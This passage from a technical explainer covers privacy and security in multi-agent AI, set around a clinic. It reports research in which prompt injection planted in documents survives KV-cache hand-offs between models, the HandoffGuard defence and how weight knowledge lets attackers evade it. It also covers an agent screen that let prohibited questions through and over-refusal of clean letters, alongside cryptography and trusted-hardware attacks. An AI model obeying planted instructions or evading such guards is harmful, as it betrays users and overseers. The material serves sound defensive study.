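Even a genuine, unaltered cache can make the receiving agent less safe. Suppose the clinic's coordinating agent runs a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in outside material, and a cheaper agent reads incoming referral letters for it. The coordinating agent can apply its training if it receives the text of a letter and reads it itself, but if it receives a KV cache, it continues from another model's reading of the letter.

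Baser and colleagues tested this with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with such training. They planted a harmless test instruction in documents and counted how often the model followed it. The "undefended" models below lack this training.

| Model that read the document | Model that answered | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Defended 8B | Defended 8B | 0.4% |
| Undefended 8B | Undefended 8B | 34.7% |
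| Undefended 8B | Defended 8B | 31.9% |
| Undefended 3B, four standard mappers | Defended 8B | 26.2% to 29.7% |
| Undefended 3B, worst mapper | Defended 8B | 44.2% |

The third row is the most informative because it involves no mapper. The defended model followed nearly as many planted instructions as the undefended one because the undefended model had read the documents. Most of the protection therefore comes from how the trained model represents outside material as it reads, so a better mapper couldn't restore it. On a second set of documents with more varied instructions, the rate rose from 2.1% to between 6.7% and 20.1%.

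The receiving model also refused fewer harmful requests. Within a model family, the share it answered rose by up to 24.6 percentage points from the hand-off alone.

Signing the cache would not help, since an honest agent can send a faithful cache of a poisoned letter. Baser and colleagues propose HandoffGuard, a small network at the receiving end that corrects a converted cache before the model uses it. They train it so that the first 32 tokens of the model's reply match those it would have produced after reading the text itself. On long prompts, the guard takes 3.6% to 8.2% of the time the model would need to read the text, so most of the time saved by sharing the cache remains.

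The researchers trained the guard to restore refusals, and it did so fairly well. In one test, the reading model had lost its safety training, and without a guard the receiving Llama model answered 51.7% of harmful requests. With the milder of two guards, it answered 26.7%, compared with 30.0% when it read the requests itself. That guard lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 percentage points.

It did not restore the defense against planted instructions, which normally lets the model ignore them and complete the user's task. The milder guard reduced the share of planted instructions that the model followed from 29.6% to 10.0%, and the stronger one reduced it to zero, but both did so by making the model refuse. With the stronger guard, the model refused 94% of the documents with planted instructions and 18% of the clean ones. At the clinic, the stronger guard would keep a poisoned letter from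 misdirecting the agent, but nobody would get the appointment that the letter requested, and some ordinary letters would fail as well.

An attacker who knows the guard's weights can also train a reading model to get around it, so the weights must stay secret. The clinic still needs to verify which model produced each cache.

A simpler remedy is to have the defended model read all outside material as text. This gives up the time latent communication would save on those documents. The clinic could still share caches of text that it wrote itself and that contains no patient data, such as the standing instructions all its agents start with.

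## Can agents use shared data without seeing it?

An agent sometimes needs a result that depends on private data without needing to see the data. Suppose the scheduling company has a program that uses a patient's age, diagnosis and medications to predict how long a visit will take. The clinic wants a prediction for Ana Ruiz without revealing her diagnosis, and the company doesn't want to hand over its program.

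There are three main ways for agents to use shared data without seeing it. With homomorphic encryption, the company computes on ciphertext it can't decrypt because, unlike the provider of an encrypted reasoning block, it doesn't have the key. With secure multi-party computation, the clinic and the company each compute on random-looking shares of the data. With a trusted execution environment, a processor decrypts the data only in memory that the machine's owner can't read.

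### Computing on ciphertext

In homomorphic encryption, the clinic creates a secret key sk, a public key pk and an evaluation key evk, which allows others to compute on ciphertext but not to decrypt it. For a message m and a function f,

Decrypt(sk, Eval(evk, Encrypt(pk, m), f)) = f(m)

The clinic encrypts Ana Ruiz's age, diagnosis and medications. The company runs its program on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted prediction, which the clinic decrypts to "40 minutes". The company doesn't learn the diagnosis or even the prediction.

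A language model can be the function f. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the client splits the prompt into tokens, looks up their input vectors and encrypts them. The server has the model's weights in plaintext and runs all 32 layers on the encrypted vectors. As long as the mathematical problem behind the encryption remains hard to solve, the server has access to the prompt's length but not its content.

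Systems for language models mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs many numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once, with small errors. A ciphertext supports only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it in a slow step called bootstrapping.

CKKS also has no direct way to compute exponentials or divide. A transformer needs both for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions. Developers replace them with approximations that are accurate only over a limited range. Fan and colleagues keep the range small by scaling the scores down, computing softmax on the small scores and then doubling repeatedly with the identity

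Softmax(2x)ᵢ = Softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ Softmax(x)ⱼ²

If two tokens have proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, squaring them gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31, the proportions the tokens would have if their scores were doubled.

### How slow is an encrypted model?

Some papers measure only prefill, in which the model reads the prompt. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that divides this work among several graphics processors (GPUs). *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) encrypts only the last 128 tokens of inputs of up to 4,096 tokens and leaves the rest public.

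Writing the reply is harder to speed up, because the model handles one token at a time and can't fill a ciphertext efficiently. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses CKKS where there are many numbers and a second scheme, based on encrypted lookup tables, where there are few. In one softmax test, CKKS alone took 44.1 seconds, the second scheme alone 57.9 seconds, and the combination 22.2 seconds.

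In most systems that run language models on encrypted data, the client has to take part after every token because the server can't read the token the model generated. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process on the server, so the client can go offline until the reply is ready. They did this with GPT-2 small, a tiny model.

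| System | Model | GPUs | Reading the prompt | Writing one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 366 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100 | 25.3 s | – |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | 33 s |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama 3 8B | 1 A100 | – | 5.2 to 6.8 min |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 77 min | 9 min |

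The first four rows are for 128 encrypted tokens, or roughly 100 words. That might be enough for the ten fields of Ana Ruiz's record, but not for her medical history.

In slides for a talk, Park and colleagues reported much faster results on eight RTX 5090s, with 15 seconds to the first token and one second for each token after that. The first figure is plausible because You and colleagues reimplemented the team's method and read 128 encrypted tokens in 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of another type, but they didn't test the one-second figure. Park and colleagues also call encrypting everything impractical and recommend leaving earlier conversation and retrieved documents in plaintext. The clinic could leave public treatment guidelines in plaintext, but not earlier messages about Ana Ruiz.

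Reported speeds for the same method can also differ greatly. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B. The *ROSETTA* team, which shares three members with the *Cachemir* team, reimplemented the method on an A100, where it took 8.2 minutes or more.

*SoK*, a review of language models that run under CKKS (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), reports that ordinary inference is about 10,000 times faster than encrypted inference. At *ROSETTA*'s best speed, a 100-token reply would take 8.6 hours, compared with about three seconds at 10,000 times that speed. *SoK* concludes that encrypted inference is now feasible but still impractical for many uses where a person is waiting.

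The client can save the server time by doing part of the work. Zama's *Inference*, a guide to the company's encryption software, describes a version in which the client computes attention and other nonlinear steps, and the server does the large matrix multiplications on encrypted data. The two exchange about 18 megabytes per token for a Llama model with a billion parameters, or 1.8 gigabytes for a 100-token reply.

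### Adding two numbers that nobody reveals

The simplest form of secure multi-party computation needs no ciphertext. Suppose Ana Ruiz's insurer needs to know how much she has spent on care this year. The clinic has charged her $340 and her pharmacy $215, and neither wants to disclose its figure. They agree to count in a circle from 0 to 999, so 1,000 becomes 0.

1. The clinic picks a random number, 712, and computes the number that completes its figure, 628. The two add up to 1,340, which counts as 340. It keeps 712 and sends 628 to the pharmacy.
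2. The pharmacy splits 215 in the same way into 459 and 756. It sends 459 to the clinic and keeps 756.
3. The clinic adds its two numbers, 712 + 459 = 1,171, and sends 171 to the insurer.
4. The pharmacy adds its two, 628 + 756 = 1,384, and sends 384.
5. The insurer adds 171 and 384 and gets 555, the correct total.

The pharmacy learns nothing about the clinic's charge from the 628, because every charge from 0 to 999 is equally consistent with it. But the method doesn't hide anything that can be worked out from the result. If the insurer told the clinic the total, the clinic could subtract its own 340 and learn what the pharmacy had charged.

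The protection also ends if the clinic and the pharmacy pool their shares. With more parties, Shamir's secret sharing can set how many must cooperate to recover the secret. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that the secret is the starting value of a polynomial of degree t, and each party gets one point on the curve. Any t + 1 points determine the curve, while t or fewer reveal nothing about the secret. With t = 1 and three parties, any two can recover the secret.

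Multiplication is harder, because the parties have to exchange messages. A common method uses random numbers a and b and their product c, all split into shares in advance. To multiply secrets x and y, the parties reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are. They then compute shares of

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

The clinic and the scheduling company could run the visit-length program this way, with the patient's data and the program's internal numbers split into shares. Each batch of multiplications takes a round of messages, and functions such as softmax take several. If a program needed 1,000 rounds and each took 50 milliseconds, the two companies would wait 50 seconds for messages alone.

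### Can it run a large model?

*PUMA* (2023) ran LLaMA-7B under multi-party computation in about five minutes. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or both. The largest model in the conventional systems had 13 billion parameters, a size first reached in 2024. For a model of about 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours per token, with gigabytes of data exchanged during the computation and terabytes for a one-time setup.

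Progress is hard to measure because the systems differ in many ways. Das and colleagues looked at 62 papers and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable published results. Some papers leave setup out of their timings, some assume a fast local network, and others simplify the model. Better cryptography contributed to the improvements in 49 of the papers, but in every paper something else had also changed.

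Combining the two techniques can reduce the traffic. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) exchanged 1.4 to 30.4 times less data than earlier combined systems, depending on the comparison.

Only four of the 62 systems protect against a participant who deviates from the protocol, so in most systems a compromised scheduling agent could corrupt the result or perhaps learn more than it should.

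### Hardware that keeps its owner out

In a trusted execution environment, the processor isolates and encrypts a program's memory. The owner of the machine can start or stop the program but isn't supposed to be able to read its data. In a process called attestation, the processor also hashes the code at startup and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.

For the visit-length prediction, the company would load its program into such an environment. The clinic would check the signature, compare the hash with that of a version it had approved, and send Ana Ruiz's data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment. This method is much faster than the other two because the program works on plaintext.

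Recent GPUs can extend this protection to large models, at a cost that depends on the hardware and how the operator sets it up:

- On Nvidia's B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1% to 3% in throughput, the amount of text processed per second. With standard software settings, the loss was 30% to 40%. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field.
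- On the older H100, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4% to 8% in throughput.
- Also on an H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that replies took about 21% longer with Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Small jobs slow down the most. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes this to extra copying between protected and unprotected memory, which matters less when the GPU has more computing to do. Even with a 30% slowdown, a three-second reply would take about four seconds, compared with hours under homomorphic encryption.

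Getting this speed requires trusting the chip's maker and design, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around the isolation. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or from processor components that programs share. In 2025, academic teams attacked server processors by placing inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption they targeted always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an attacker can see when a value there repeats. Some of the attacks recovered attestation keys, which let an attacker forge proof that a program is running in protected memory when it isn't.

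These attacks require physical access to the machine, which chip makers generally don't promise to protect against. But if the scheduling company owns the server, it has that access, and it is the party the clinic wants to keep out. The clinic would be safer with a machine at a third company that has no interest in the data.

Attestation also only shows which program is running. If the approved program writes Ana Ruiz's diagnosis into its answer or an ordinary log, the hardware won't stop it. A language model inside the environment can overshare in the same ways as one outside.

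### Encryption that doesn't depend on the agent

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies cryptography to hand-offs between agents. The team, mostly from J.P. Morgan, assumes that a language model will sometimes choose the wrong data, so it puts the protection in ordinary code around the model. The framework has three levels.

At level 1, agents exchange plaintext. This is only for public information, such as the clinic's opening hours.

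At level 2, each cell of a database has a policy that names who may read it. A tool encrypts the cell before passing it to the agent that requested it. The tool uses identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as "diabetes nurse", can serve as a public key. A central authority uses a master key to issue the matching private keys. If the clinic's agent fetches Ana Ruiz's diagnosis by mistake and sends it to the scheduler, the scheduler gets ciphertext it can't decrypt. The authority has to be trustworthy, since it can create every private key.

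At level 3, the agent can compute with private data, and a program called a security wrapper encrypts the result. By default, only someone who may read every input can decrypt it, the same rule that FIDES uses for its labels. This prevents indirect leaks. Suppose the scheduler may see Ana Ruiz's phone number and preferred times but not her diagnosis, and it asks for the phone number if she has diabetes and the preferred times if she doesn't. Which answer it received would reveal whether she has diabetes. Because the answer depends on the diagnosis, the wrapper encrypts it so that the scheduler can't read it.

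The default rule would also hide most statistics, since few people are allowed to read every patient's record. Developers can therefore approve specific tools, such as one that computes an average, and give those tools' results a more permissive policy.

People make all of these decisions. In the tests, people wrote the policy for each type of data. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe no way for the agents to choose a level themselves. Data without a policy gets no protection, and the team considers automatic labeling an open problem.

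### What AgentCrypt guarantees

The formal guarantee assumes an attacker who controls all the random choices of the language model, but not the wrapper. It compares the real system with an ideal one whose database returns only permitted entries. The system is secure if no efficient test D can tell the two apart with an advantage of 2^(−λ) or more:

|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal) = 1]| < 2^(−λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which the designers can increase for stronger protection. The guarantee covers privacy but not correctness, so an agent that makes a mistake may return the wrong patient's record, encrypted for the people allowed to read it.

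The team used GPT-4o to generate several hundred test questions and matching databases, modeled on privacy laws for health, education and finance, and checked them by hand. The agents had to find the right database and the right rows or columns, then either choose a tool (for sums, minimums, maximums, percentiles or retrieving single values) or give no answer. They made these choices correctly in at least 85% of cases.

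| Error | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong database | 5.5% |
| Wrong tool | 4.0% |
| Timeout or other runtime error | 3.5% |
| Wrong rows or columns | 1.4% |

Karthikeyan and colleagues report that privacy held in 100% of cases. This follows mostly from the design, since the wrapper encrypts every result under some policy. The 100% figure doesn't show that the policies were right. In one kind of error, a user asked for the average of a whole column and the agent selected only that user's row, so the average was the value in that row. If the clinic let everyone read averages, the same mistake with Ana Ruiz's row would disclose her data, unless the tool refused to average small groups.

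In another test, an extra agent screened questions for compliance. It let through questions about which person had the highest or lowest value, although its instructions explicitly prohibited them. Protection then depended entirely on who could decrypt the answer.

The accuracy tests may not have involved computing on ciphertext. The main text describes an agent that works with an encrypted dataset, but according to an appendix, the agent's tools used unencrypted data and the wrapper encrypted the results. If so, anyone who could read the agent's memory could also read the data.

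The team separately measured homomorphic encryption, for data that even the agent mustn't see. Sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a small cloud server. That is fast enough for a clinic to sort 50 patients by urgency overnight, but too slow to do while a caller waits. Key switching then converts the result from the database's key to the recipient's without decrypting it.

Encryption also stops protecting data once it is decrypted. In one set-up, the user gave an agent the secret key so it could read the result and pass it on. An attacker who compromised that agent could read everything the user was allowed to see.

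### When the result reveals the data

Hiding the inputs achieves little if the output reveals them. If the company's program predicts 40 minutes only for patients with diabetes, the clinic discloses the diagnosis when it books a 40-minute slot. The clinic could avoid this by booking 40 minutes for everyone, but that would waste time on most visits.

Harmless results can also add up to a harmful one, as agents' separate answers can. Suppose an agent may ask for average blood-sugar readings but not individual ones. The average for 20 patients is 6.2, and the average for the same group without Ana Ruiz is 6.0. Her reading is therefore

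20 × 6.2 − 19 × 6.0 = 10.0

which strongly suggests diabetes. Karthikeyan and colleagues propose adding differential privacy to limit such inferences, at the cost of less accurate results.

Someone therefore has to decide which functions to allow, for whom and how often. This is manageable for a few fixed calculations, such as a total or a visit length, but much harder for a language model, because the function it computes depends on the prompt. A request to summarize Ana Ruiz's record and a request to copy it use the same encrypted model, and the host can't tell them apart.

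The host also can't see whether an encrypted referral letter contains planted instructions. The clinic can check what it sends and what it decrypts, but not the computation in between. Fan and colleagues assume the server runs the right program, so their system doesn't protect against a server that runs a different one.

Trusted hardware makes checks easier because the program inside it works on plaintext. The clinic could require a program that filters every message and keeps a log encrypted for the clinic's auditor, then use attestation to confirm that the hardware is running that program. With homomorphic encryption or secret sharing, the filter would have to run under the same protection as the model, which would further slow an already slow system.
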